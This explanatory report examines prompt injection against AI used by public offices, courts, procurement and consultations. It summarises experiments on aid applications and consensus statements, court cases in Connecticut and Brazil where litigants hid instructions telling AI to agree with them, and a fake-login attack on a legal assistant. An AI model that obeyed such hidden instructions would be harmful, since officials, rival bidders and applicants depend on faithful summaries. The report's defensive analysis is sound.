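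However, the city shouldn't assume that officials accept whatever an algorithm recommends. Cisneros-González and colleagues point out that the public-sector experiments of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) don't support that assumption. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also studied "selective adherence", in which people follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits their existing beliefs. For example, an officer who already considers C a reliable builder might question a low mark for C but accept an inflated one.

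An attack can succeed without automation bias. If a trusted colleague had written the same false summary, the officer might have accepted that too, because checking it would mean reading all five bids. The city therefore has to give its officers the time and documents they need to find an error, as well as telling them to be more sceptical of machines. None of the recent experiments described here tested officials on their own cases, so they don't show how often a procurement officer would notice a manipulated mark.

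### What the officer needs to see

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people refuse unsafe actions. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval request. Each person had to approve or refuse 12 requests, six unsafe and six legitimate.

| Information in the request | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
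| Short description | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version quotes the user's restriction to totals only. It then states, with links to the supporting steps, that the agent built the attachment from the full invoice data and would send it to the auditor. A program writes this statement from its own records, because an injection could also distort the agent's account of what it did.

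Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long logs of an agent's actions.

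Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' test were unsafe, far more than an officer would normally see. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and officers responded as the volunteers did to the last version, they would have about a 76 per cent chance of stopping the unsafe request but would also refuse about 140 legitimate ones. In practice, they would probably become less careful long before they reached the unsafe request.

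For the final decision, the AI should link each claim in its summary to the page that supports it and show whether the city or a bidder wrote that page. The summary should also list every award criterion, including those for which the AI found no evidence. The list makes some omissions visible, but an injection could still lead the AI to cite a weak passage and ignore a damaging one.

### What to check

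Officials also need to know what to look for. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines published by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch in 2026, Helming and Marsh criticise the common advice to keep a "human in the loop". They object that it often doesn't specify what people should check in an AI's output beyond facts and obvious bias. An accurate output can still steer a decision through what it includes and emphasises. In the tender, a summary could focus on the risks of A's method and the benefits of C's without making a false statement.

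Helming and Marsh recommend naming one person responsible for how a team uses the chatbot and another to check that use. The responsible person records what the chatbot contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which alternatives she considered. If the record is missing, the checker sends the work back. This is meant to prevent approval without real review. The team also periodically discusses samples of its work to find repeated problems.

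The guidelines are for people who use chatbots to develop policy, so the city would have to adapt them. The officer could record which pages of each bid she read and why she kept or changed each mark. Even a complete record would not prove that the officer's checks could have found an attack, so the checker should open some of the cited pages herself as well as review the officer's notes.

### Reviewing cases without the AI

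Helming and Marsh give the example of an official who lists the main issues before consulting a chatbot, so that she can later see how it changed her view. The procurement officer could likewise read the bids and mark their methods before seeing the AI's marks. If she gave C's method 20 and the AI gave it 30, she would have a specific difference to investigate. If she had seen the 30 first, she might have looked for reasons to support it.

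This would be too much work for a city that handles thousands of grant applications, but officers could fully review a random sample. The earlier formula for repeated attack attempts also gives the approximate chance that the sample includes at least one manipulated case, with p as the share of cases reviewed and n as the number manipulated. With 20 manipulated cases, a 2 per cent sample has about a 33 per cent chance of including at least one, and a 10 per cent sample about 88 per cent. If only one case is manipulated, the chance equals the share reviewed. The officers also have to recognise the manipulation. Sampling can therefore reveal a trick that many applicants use, but it would usually miss a single attack. For a €50 million contract, the city should have someone mark every bid without the AI.

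The sample has to be random. If the AI chose which cases needed a full review, an injection could lead it to treat a manipulated application as routine.

### Decisions that can be undone

Since some attacks will get past the officer, the city also needs time to correct a decision. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that systems use drafts, trial runs and deletions that users can reverse where possible. The city's AI already saves its ranking as a draft for the officer. The city could also wait between announcing the winner and signing the contract.

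During that time, the losing bidders could see their marks and the reasons for them. Company A has a strong reason to look for mistakes, but it can't inspect C's confidential bid to find the hidden instruction. So if A complains, someone who hasn't seen the AI's marks should mark both bids again. The city would need to keep the original files, the AI's output and the officer's record for this. Correcting the ranking would be much more expensive once the city has signed the contract and C has started building.

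## AI that handles submissions to public offices and courts

The procurement officer has to read company C's bid even if she suspects it contains a hidden instruction. A benefits office also has to read what its applicants submit, and a court has to read submissions from the people who bring cases before it. The people who make these submissions stand to gain from a favourable decision, but they also know facts that no official record contains, such as why a family suddenly needs emergency aid. The office could have staff read the submissions instead of its AI, but reading them is usually the work it wants the AI to do.

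A public office can't reject a file just because it contains a planted instruction. The applicant may still qualify for aid, and someone else, such as an adviser who filled in the form, may have written the instruction. The office has to keep the instruction from affecting the decision and still decide the case on its merits.

Public bodies already use AI to handle submissions. Cisneros-González and colleagues give the example of Red.es, a Spanish national body that promotes digital technology. Its AI system summarises technical reports submitted under a grant programme and checks their coherence before an officer validates the result. The government of the Balearic Islands has invited bids for a network of AI agents to help its staff with case files.

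### A test on municipal aid applications

Cisneros-González and colleagues built a prototype of such an assistant and attacked it. It handles three real aid schemes from a partner municipality: a housing allowance for young people, a grant that helps small businesses go digital, and emergency social aid. The assistant reads the application form and attachments, then prepares a summary, a checklist of requirements, a proposal on eligibility and a suggestion about where to send the file. An officer would make the final decision.

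An ordinary program worked out the correct result for each file from the official values on the form. The researchers used applicants who did not qualify, and the attacks never changed the official values. For example, the form might state an income above the limit while an attachment gives a lower one. The attack succeeds if the assistant reports the lower figure as the applicant's income.

The attacks had six aims and used five places for the attacker's text: free-text answers, form fields, the body of an attachment, hidden text or metadata, and table cells. The researchers wrote five versions of each combination, including direct commands and messages that posed as an authority. They ran every version on four fairly light models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small) under five conditions, which makes 3,000 runs. The conditions were no defence, marks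 on outsiders' text, separation of that text from the instructions, a filter, and all three defences together. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent:

| Attacker's aim | No defence | Marks | Separation | Filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the applicant proposed as eligible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Have unmet requirements marked as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Falsify the summary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
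| Send the file to the wrong place | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Extract the office's internal rules | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| All aims | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The combined defences reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 15.8 to 2.3 per cent, but they did little against the attacks a dishonest applicant would be most likely to try, which aim to make him appear eligible, have missing requirements ticked off, or improve the summary. These attacks succeeded in 14 of 300 runs (100 per aim) without a defence and in 12 of 300 with all three defences. Almost all of the improvement came from attacks with other aims, such as having the office send the file to the archive, which few applicants would want, or inserting a different account number, which a dishonest adviser might try in order to substitute his own.

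Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest that the defences can detect a command but don't check where a value came from. A command to archive the file is out of place in an application, so the filter can remove it, but a false income looks like any other income. Most of the falsified summaries the researchers inspected repeated a plausible number from the attacker's text. Direct commands to change the record usually failed, or the assistant reported them as a discrepancy.

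The researchers call this a "provenance gap" and present it as a hypothesis. It fits the experiments by Choi and colleagues, in which a filter that searched for commands detected none of the forged records. But the AI judge that scored the attacks counted only 30 of the 500 attempts to falsify a summary as successful, and a few of those were false alarms. The judge also agreed only moderately with human reviewers about the requirements.

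The judge rated how much harm each successful attack would cause if the officer acted on it, from 0 to 4. Misrouting had the highest success rate but an average harm of only 1, while false payment details and leaked rules averaged 4. An office that looked only at success rates would therefore mainly guard against the least harmful attack. However, misrouting counts on this scale as a procedural error without direct material consequences. That seems too mild for emergency aid, since a family whose application is in the archive gets no money until someone finds it.

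Attacks worked better in visible text than in hidden text. They succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time in free-text answers and 11.5 per cent in the body of an attachment, compared with 4.7 per cent in hidden text or metadata. A check for white text would have missed the most effective attacks. The difference might be smaller with real documents, because the researchers gave the models each attachment as a structured record that separated hidden text from visible content. Software that extracts text from a PDF may mix the two, and Khodayari and colleagues found that injected instructions on web pages worked better in plain text.

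The success rate of attacks also varied by model, from 1.9 per cent against the most resistant of the four to 15.1 per cent against the least resistant. According to Cisneros-González and colleagues, even the most resistant model offered no special protection against false values.

Without a defence, the assistant got every item right in 80.5 per cent of honest applications. With all three defences, which gave the strongest protection, it did so in 59.0 per cent. The marks caused the drop, since they had the same effect on their own, while the filter alone had none.

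Suppose an office receives 10,000 honest applications and another 100 with an injection, which is close to the rate among job applicants. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden injections in about 1 per cent. At the rates in the municipal test, adding the other two defences to the filter would stop about three more attacks, but the office would get at least one item wrong in about 2,150 more honest files. Most offices would probably do better with the filter alone.

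The test involved no real applicants, officers or PDF files. It used a fixed set of attacks and a simple filter. An attacker who kept revising the text would probably succeed more often, as adaptive attackers did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. A better filter might catch more commands, but it would detect a false income only if it compared the figure with the form.

### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

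In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a dispute over health records, hid instructions for AI models in a motion he filed in Connecticut Superior Court. He wrote in tiny white letters on a white page that any AI model reviewing the motion should agree with it and help reverse a clerk's earlier refusal. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* publicized the case in August.

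A person found the text because the layout looked odd, but two accounts differ on who it was. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) credits Judge Walter Spader, who noticed unusual white space while reading on paper. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* credits a court worker who compared the spacing with Elliott's earlier filings.

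The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself. According to the decision of 6 August, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, Elliott hid text again after a specific warning, and once more on the morning of the hearing. He said he was auditing the court's AI systems because some of its orders consisted of the single word "DENIED" and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He described the later messages as a joke, but the judge did not believe him.

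Elliott's wording counts against the audit explanation. To find out whether an AI was reading his motion, he could have asked for a harmless sign, such as an unusual word in the reply. Some researchers who hid prompts in academic preprints offered a similar defence. One said the prompts were traps for reviewers who secretly used AI. According to Search Engine Journal, Zhicheng Lin, who analysed 18 such manuscripts, responded that a trap would tell the AI not to review the paper, but these prompts asked for praise.

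The hidden text had no effect on the case. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, and according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings*, the judge had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, therefore classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident.

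The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that 404 Media later asked ChatGPT to decide the motion, and it decided against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT said that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they were a reason to doubt his good faith. This single test of a consumer product is weak evidence about the tools a court might use.

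Judge Spader held that the attempt was enough for a sanction. He compared it to an *ex parte* communication, a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. Connecticut's new court rule on AI covers unreliable output, such as invented cases, so he relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. Bush and Gray think this is the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court.

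Elliott lost the right to file electronically and now has to bring paper filings to the court. The sanction makes hidden text harder to use, since software can no longer copy white letters straight from his file. But he has pointed out that the court scans paper filings, so pale grey text could still reach a computer. His case continues, and he may still use AI to prepare documents if he checks the results.

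The judge himself used AI to prepare the decision. Google's Gemini translated a Brazilian ruling for him, and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw helped him check his authorities. Neither party had written that material. A court can therefore use AI for much of its work without giving it the litigants' submissions.

### A hidden command in a Brazilian labour case

In the Brazilian case, the court did use AI to read filings. A worker had claimed about R$842,500 in overtime, severance pay and other sums before a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará. The petition contained a hidden command that, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, told the court's AI to treat the petition lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. An article by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, dates the ruling to 12 May 2026.

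Galileu, an AI system used in Brazil's labour courts, flagged the passage containing hidden commands before the model processed it. The court fined the worker's two lawyers 10 per cent of the amount in dispute, or about US$16,000, and referred them to the bar. The screening worked in this case, but nobody knows how many hidden commands Galileu has missed.

An opponent usually challenges the documents in a case, so the lawyers may also have meant the hidden command for an AI tool on the employer's side. JetStream's *AI Advisory*, a security company's summary of the ruling, mentions that opposing lawyers may use such tools. The employer did not defend the case, however. The court punished the lawyers for the hidden command but still upheld the valid part of the worker's claim.

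Other Brazilian courts have responded with guidance. CIJMG (2026), a technical note from an intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, describes deliberate prompt injection as a form of procedural fraud and the judge's own conduct when using AI as the most effective barrier against it. The Acre state court adopted the note in July, together with a federal court's security protocol against prompt injection (Tribunal de Justiça do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

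The confidence in judges expressed in the note is hard to reconcile with the evidence. In Parauapebas, software identified the command. In the experiments on human review, most people failed to notice that an attacker had compromised their AI agent, even with warnings. Judge Spader and his staff did notice the hidden text, but they had the document itself rather than an AI's summary.

### Lawyers' own AI tools

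Lawyers who use AI can be exposed to prompt injection even if the court uses none. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports a warning from Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana that an opponent could hide instructions in a witness statement or an expert report, where the other side's AI would read them while summarising the evidence.

In December 2025, according to Mondaq, researchers from PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Vincent, an AI assistant on the legal research platform vLex. They hid text in a document, disguised as a witness quotation, and gave the document to Vincent. When they asked Vincent for the document's quotations, a fake login page appeared over the chat window. A lawyer who typed in a password would have sent it to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

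Thomson Reuters sells a competing assistant, CoCounsel, and claims that hidden text can't influence it. CoCounsel uses optical character recognition, which reads a document by how the page looks and so picks up only visible text. This would probably have removed Elliott's white letters, though software may still detect very faint print that a hurried reader overlooks. It would not remove the visible text that worked best in the municipal test.

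### Hidden instructions in tenders

Public warnings about tenders describe much the same attack as company C's. Computer Weekly's *How AI can attack corporate decision-making* reports on a talk by Matthew Sutton of the company Advai at a 2025 event in London. Sutton said that bidders who expect a language model to summarise their bids could hide instructions in them to present their own bid more favourably or to ignore the others. He said this requires no advanced programming skills, and he thought it unrealistic to expect people to check the sources behind every answer, because an AI that needed so much checking would not be worth using.

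Sutton described a possibility and gave no example of a tender where it had happened. The lack of a public case is only weakly reassuring because outsiders can't search confidential bids. Having the AI read each bid separately would block an instruction to ignore rival bids, but an instruction to praise the bidder's own bid could still work.

### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania has the best-known plan to use AI in public procurement. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with a female avatar, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes his promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". According to Context's *Albania's new AI bot minister*, Diella's job was to manage all government tenders with private companies.

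Diella has demonstrably answered questions and helped with paperwork. It began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. By September 2025, a government website listed more than 900,000 interactions and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes a November 2026 video message in which the avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. The avatar also presented version 4.0, which lets citizens describe what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps prepare the document. All these figures come from the government and concern citizens' paperwork, not bids.

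In February 2026, an Albanian IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence that Diella had begun making decisions autonomously. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the Public Procurement Agency said in September that the procurement project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

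At a ceremony in November 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 17 November 2026). AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, a much smaller role than choosing winners. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he says anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. These are still plans, so nobody can yet judge how either system handles a hostile bid.

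Under the plans described in Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, Diella would manage a virtual file on every business, so companies would no longer gather documents for each bid. If officials fill these files from public registers, a bidder will have fewer chances to submit a forged certificate or hide text in an annex. But a false entry in a company's file would then affect every bid it makes, and bidders would presumably still write their own prices and proposed methods. Albeu doesn't report which registers would supply the files or who could edit them.

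The magazine Kosovo 2.0 objects that independent experts can't check Diella for errors or security flaws because they have no access to its source code. The government told Context that it had built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure service.

Human control of Diella is also unclear. EUISS (2025), an analysis from the European Union's security research institute, notes the government's assurances that Diella would work under human supervision and that elected officials would formally make the decisions. It objects that Diella would still select and arrange the information those officials use. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* found it uncertain how much supervision there would be. A year later, ABC Color reported that the government had never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.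 The opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

EUISS warns that Diella's fame makes it an attractive target. EUISS suggests that attackers could get in through prompt injection, by using stolen login details or by deceiving staff, and could use Diella to reach other government systems. These are predictions about a system that will handle sensitive data, and EUISS describes no actual attack.

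Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed and operates Diella, for corruption. They suspect AKSHI officials of manipulating tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and in December 2025 a court put senior officials under house arrest. ABC Color found no indication that anyone had used Diella's platform for the alleged offences.

The investigation matters for Diella's security because the operator is a trusted party in the usual threat model for prompt injection. An AI that ignored every hidden instruction in every bid could still favour a company if someone at the agency changed the AI's rules or the company's virtual file. The manual checks Rama promised would help a losing bidder uncover this only if the bidder could see those rules and files as well as the bids.

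## AI that speaks for citizens or sums up their views

A resident who answers a public consultation is entitled to tell the city what to decide, whereas Company C has no right to tell it who should win the tender. Suppose the city asks residents whether to build its new hospital on the old market square, and an AI summarises the replies for the council. One resident writes that the report must conclude that the square is the wrong place. He may just be expressing a strong opinion, or he may be addressing the AI, hoping it will disregard everyone else's replies.

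It is often unclear from the wording which he meant, so it is more useful to look at what his reply can affect. He is entitled to count as one resident and to have the council consider his reasons, but not to decide how the AI treats other people's replies. If the system can prevent his text from affecting more than his own share of the result, nobody has to guess his intention.

### An experiment with consensus statements

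In a 2023 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, people in Britain, in groups of about five, wrote their opinions on questions such as the minimum wage. A language model used these opinions to draft consensus statements, which are short texts meant to express what a group can agree on. The participants criticised the drafts and chose a final version. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

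Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, reused the opinions to test what happens when one participant attacks. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they used 62 questions that begin with "Should", each with three to six opinions. The test had four steps:

1. A classifier labels each opinion as agreeing (+1), ambiguous (0) or disagreeing (−1). The average of the labels is the group's net position.
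2. A language model writes a consensus statement, and the classifier labels that too.
3. The researchers replace one opinion with an injection, and the model writes a new statement.
4. They compare the labels of the two statements.

The result is

agreement rate = pairs in which the label stayed the same ÷ all pairs

A lower rate means the attacks changed more statements. The researchers wrote injections for and against each policy in five styles: emotional appeals, false authority, invented statistics, direct orders, and claims that the group could never agree. They tested the small models Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano, and Apertus 8B.

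All three models were vulnerable, especially when opinion was evenly divided. Attacks for or against a policy worked best in groups that held the opposite view. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, although the uncertainty was large. Statements on education and the environment changed more often than those on public spending or infrastructure.

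Some of the damage in divided groups may have little to do with injection. Suppose two residents favour the market square, two oppose it and one is unsure, so the net position is 0. If an attacker replaces the unsure reply with an injection against the square, the net position falls to −0.2. A faithful summary would also change if the unsure resident decided to oppose the plan, but the agreement rate treats any change as a success for the attack. A fairer test would also replace the opinion with an ordinary opposing one and measure how much further the injection moves the result. The comparison between styles avoids this problem because every style replaces an opinion in the same way.

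The researchers also looked at which political parties would benefit from the attacks. Attacks that moved a statement towards the manifestos of the Conservatives and Reform UK succeeded more often than those that favoured left-wing parties such as the Scottish National Party and Sinn Féin. This difference appeared mainly in groups with a clear majority. The parties took no part in the experiment, and the researchers used a language model to infer their positions from their manifestos.

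Even without an attack, 56 to 63 per cent of the models' statements did not match the group's net position (56 per cent for the model from the original experiment). Gudiño and colleagues therefore measured attacks only on statements that had matched without one. Their standard is strict, since any net position above zero counts as agreement. If three residents favour the square and two oppose it, a summary that calls the group divided counts as a mismatch, although many readers would accept it.

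### Protecting a divided result

Gudiño and colleagues combined three defences. First, a detector replaced any injections it found with a note that the opinion had been deleted. Other models then reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, a looser version of the typed inputs that Jacob and colleagues use. Finally, Gudiño's team trained the summarising model further, rewarding it for statements that matched the net position.

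With all three defences, no attack that opposed a group's position on a policy changed the group's statement. Such attacks had done the most damage without the defences. Most of the improvement came from the further training. The detector and the structured opinions alone gave inconsistent results, and when a group was almost evenly split they sometimes did worse than no defence.

Even without an attack, the full system still often produced a statement clearly for or against the policy when it should have reported that opinion was split. In groups with a clear majority, the remaining errors were mostly milder, with a clear statement becoming ambiguous. The training also had a drawback when there was no attack. The system changed its label in fewer than 20 per cent of cases for most net positions, but in 55 to 80 per cent of cases near −0.5.

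The city could avoid much of this by having an ordinary program count the labels. The program would report that two residents were in favour, two were against and one was unsure, and no model would have to turn those numbers into a single conclusion. Fixed labels also suit a consultation better than a tender, because a resident who tricks the classifier into recording him as an opponent gets only the vote he could have cast honestly. In a tender, company C would gain an advantage it didn't deserve by tricking a model into giving it a high mark.

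The council can't learn from a count why people object, so a model would still have to summarise their reasons. An injection could affect which reasons the model emphasises. Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge that structured summaries can lose nuance or introduce reasons that nobody gave, and they suggest letting participants choose between several summaries. They also suggest writing local statements first and combining them in stages, so that an injection initially affects only one neighbourhood's statement.

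The detector flagged 99.3 per cent of the injections and none of the genuine opinions. But it may wrongly flag some opinions in a real consultation. The participants were answering a policy question and had little reason to say what a summary should contain, whereas residents often tell a council what its report should say. Deleting such a reply would exclude a citizen's view because of how he phrased it. The council could instead record his position, ignore any instruction about other people's replies, and have a person read the original.

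The experiment covers only a narrow range of attacks, all in ordinary prose and none revised to defeat the defence. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks show how much such tests can overstate a defence's strength. Larger models might resist these particular texts better. The researchers also left out the later stages of the original experiment, in which participants could reject a distorted draft. Because there were never more than six opinions, the attacker always supplied at least a sixth of the text, so the results don't show how far one injection could change a summary of 10,000 replies.

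### AI candidates

In 2024, candidates in three countries offered voters an AI that would speak or decide for them. These systems differed in what they could read, who could change them, and how much depended on their answers.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, govern in his place. Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming man seeks to make artificial intelligence the mayor of Cheyenne* (2024) reports that he wrote VIC's instructions and wanted it to cast all of the mayor's votes. He gave it the city's ordinances and said he would supply the documents for each decision. Straight Arrow News' *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions* quotes him as saying that he would not read those "big, thick documents" himself.

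Council papers can include applications and letters from people who want a particular decision, so VIC would have read the same kind of text as the city's procurement AI, but no officer would have checked its proposal. Miller's choice of documents would also have mattered. The Powell Tribune reports that he had a limit of 8,000 characters, or a few pages, for supporting documents, and that he had seen council documents of more than 400 pages. Unless he found another way to load them, he would have had to choose what to give VIC from papers he didn't intend to read himself.

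Miller said he had tried to build biases into VIC to see whether the model would resist them, and he concluded that it was unbiased. This is weak evidence, because Miller both wrote the instructions and judged the result.

OpenAI had power over VIC too. It bans the use of ChatGPT for political campaigning, and in June CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported that OpenAI had shut down tools for two AI candidates. *The rise and fall of America’s AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) describes how Miller soon rebuilt VIC on the same service. The ban was therefore easy to evade, but a mayor who relied on VIC could have lost it at any time. The county clerk ruled that VIC could not be a candidate because it was not a registered voter, so only Miller could stand. He received 327 of 11,036 votes.

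In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament in Brighton Pavilion with an avatar called AI Steve. Euronews (2024) reports that voters had to enter personal information before they could talk to it and help create policies. Volunteers called "validators" would spend a few minutes a week checking the suggestions, to stop "daft policies". If Endacott had won, he would have sat in parliament himself.

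Validators from outside the campaign team checked proposals, but an organised group could sign up as both creators and validators and approve its own. According to The Conversation, Endacott also ran Neural Voice, the company behind the avatar. Voters would therefore have had to trust the candidate's own company that AI Steve reported constituents' views faithfully.

The software engineer Takahiro Anno gave his avatar, AI Anno, a smaller role when he ran for governor of Tokyo. It answered questions about his manifesto by phone and in the comments of a YouTube stream. *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, by an outside developer, suggests that it probably looked up answers in the manifesto, but this is a guess. In 2022, users got the recruitment company's Twitter bot to say embarrassing things. A hostile caller might have done the same to AI Anno, which spoke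 in Anno's voice, but could not have changed the manifesto that way.

Separately, the public could influence the manifesto by proposing changes. *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*, a summary by campaign member Nishio, lists several rounds of changes based on these proposals. The team managed the changes on GitHub, a service that keeps a history of every edit. Anno finished fifth of 56 candidates with 154,638 votes.

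### Team Mirai

Anno won a seat in Japan's upper house in 2025 and now leads the party Team Mirai, which won 11 lower-house seats in 2026. *Team Mirai and Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the party's AI Interviewer, which explains an issue to voters, asks about their experience and challenges their reasoning. The party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions through its AI policy app before the election.

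Team Mirai's politicians still decided what to do with the suggestions. After reviewing dozens of suggestions about the sales tax, the party proposed keeping the tax at its current level, while the major parties promised to cut it. A prompt injection in one suggestion would therefore have had to influence people as well as software. But the party also decides how the AI Interviewer presents an issue, so the party can affect people's opinions before collecting them.

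| System | What it read | Who could change it | Use of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | Miller's instructions and the documents he chose | Miller, while OpenAI could end his access | All the mayor's votes, if Miller had won |
| AI Steve | Voters' conversations and suggestions | Endacott's campaign and company, with volunteers checking policies | Policies for Endacott to represent |
| AI Anno | The manifesto and voters' questions | The campaign team, partly in response to public proposals | Answers to voters |
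| AI Interviewer | Voters' questions, experiences and suggestions | Team Mirai | Material for the party's politicians |

Team Mirai publishes its software as open source, so outsiders can inspect the code, but they can't tell from the code alone whether the party runs that version or which replies it leaves out. This now matters beyond one small party. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the governing Liberal Democratic Party had agreed to use two of Team Mirai's other tools, including one that summarises bills for the public.

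The operators of these systems all had more control over them than any outsider did. Albania's Diella, a government procurement system, raises the same problem, but bidders can't avoid it as easily as voters can reject a candidate's chatbot at the next election.

### Voting advice without injection

A voting advice application asks people about political issues and recommends the candidates or parties whose answers are closest to theirs. Smartvote, the main one in Switzerland, produced 2.1 million recommendations in 2023. Its inputs are numbers that represent fixed choices, so nobody can hide a command in them. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) still identifies 11 ways to manipulate its advice.

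The simplest is for candidates to soften their answers. On most questions, Smartvote records "no" as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. If the voter gives every question the same weight, the distance between a voter and a candidate is

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between their answers)

Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Suppose a voter answers "yes" to two questions. One candidate answers "yes" and "no", and another answers "rather yes" and "rather no":

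| Candidate | Differences from the voter | Smartvote distance | Simple sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answers | 0 and 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild answers | 25 and 75 | 79 | 100 |

Smartvote can rank a candidate who gives mild answers above one who gives strong answers, even when both agree with the voter on the same question and disagree on another. Berdoz and colleagues recalculated its recommendations from the 2023 election as if all of a party's candidates had softened their answers. In the best case for a party, its candidates appeared among the top recommendations 248 per cent more often. Such softening would be hard to detect, because "rather yes" is close to the true view of a candidate who means "yes".

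The people who run the application can manipulate it too:

| Who | Change | Largest estimated gain in recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Choose answers to match as many voters as possible | 259 per cent |
| Party | Field more candidates | 345 per cent |
| Operator | Change the formula | 105 per cent |
| Operator | Change how the system breaks ties | 210 per cent |
| Question writer | Keep only favourable questions | 261 per cent |

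These are best-case estimates from simulations, and the researchers don't claim that anyone has used the methods. Some methods require information an attacker might not have, such as voters' answers, but a small sample can be enough. With data from only 1 per cent of voters, the researchers designed a candidate who would appear among the top recommendations for about half of Zurich's users.

Berdoz and colleagues suggest replacing the squared differences with a simple sum, which Germany's Wahl-O-Mat uses. Softening a party's answers would then increase its recommendations by 46 per cent on average instead of 207. The simple sum also matched voters with their preferred party slightly more often. They also suggest letting candidates answer only "yes" or "no", and limiting how many candidates from one party the system can recommend to a voter. The researchers have not tested these changes extensively,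 and warn that they could cause other harm.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Anyone who has the answers can repeat Smartvote's calculation and see the effect of each choice, which is much harder with a chatbot. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested an ordinary language model as a voting adviser in Germany. Its advice would have matched most respondents with a party closer to their views, and those with little formal education or interest in politics would have benefited most. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and almost never recommended two left-wing parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

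Atkinson and Saproza warn that such biases are extremely difficult to trace. The standard formula isn't neutral either, since Berdoz and colleagues found that changing the formula alone could double a party's recommendations. Part of the AfD difference may therefore come from how the comparison was made, but it is harder to explain in this way why a model hardly ever recommends two particular parties.

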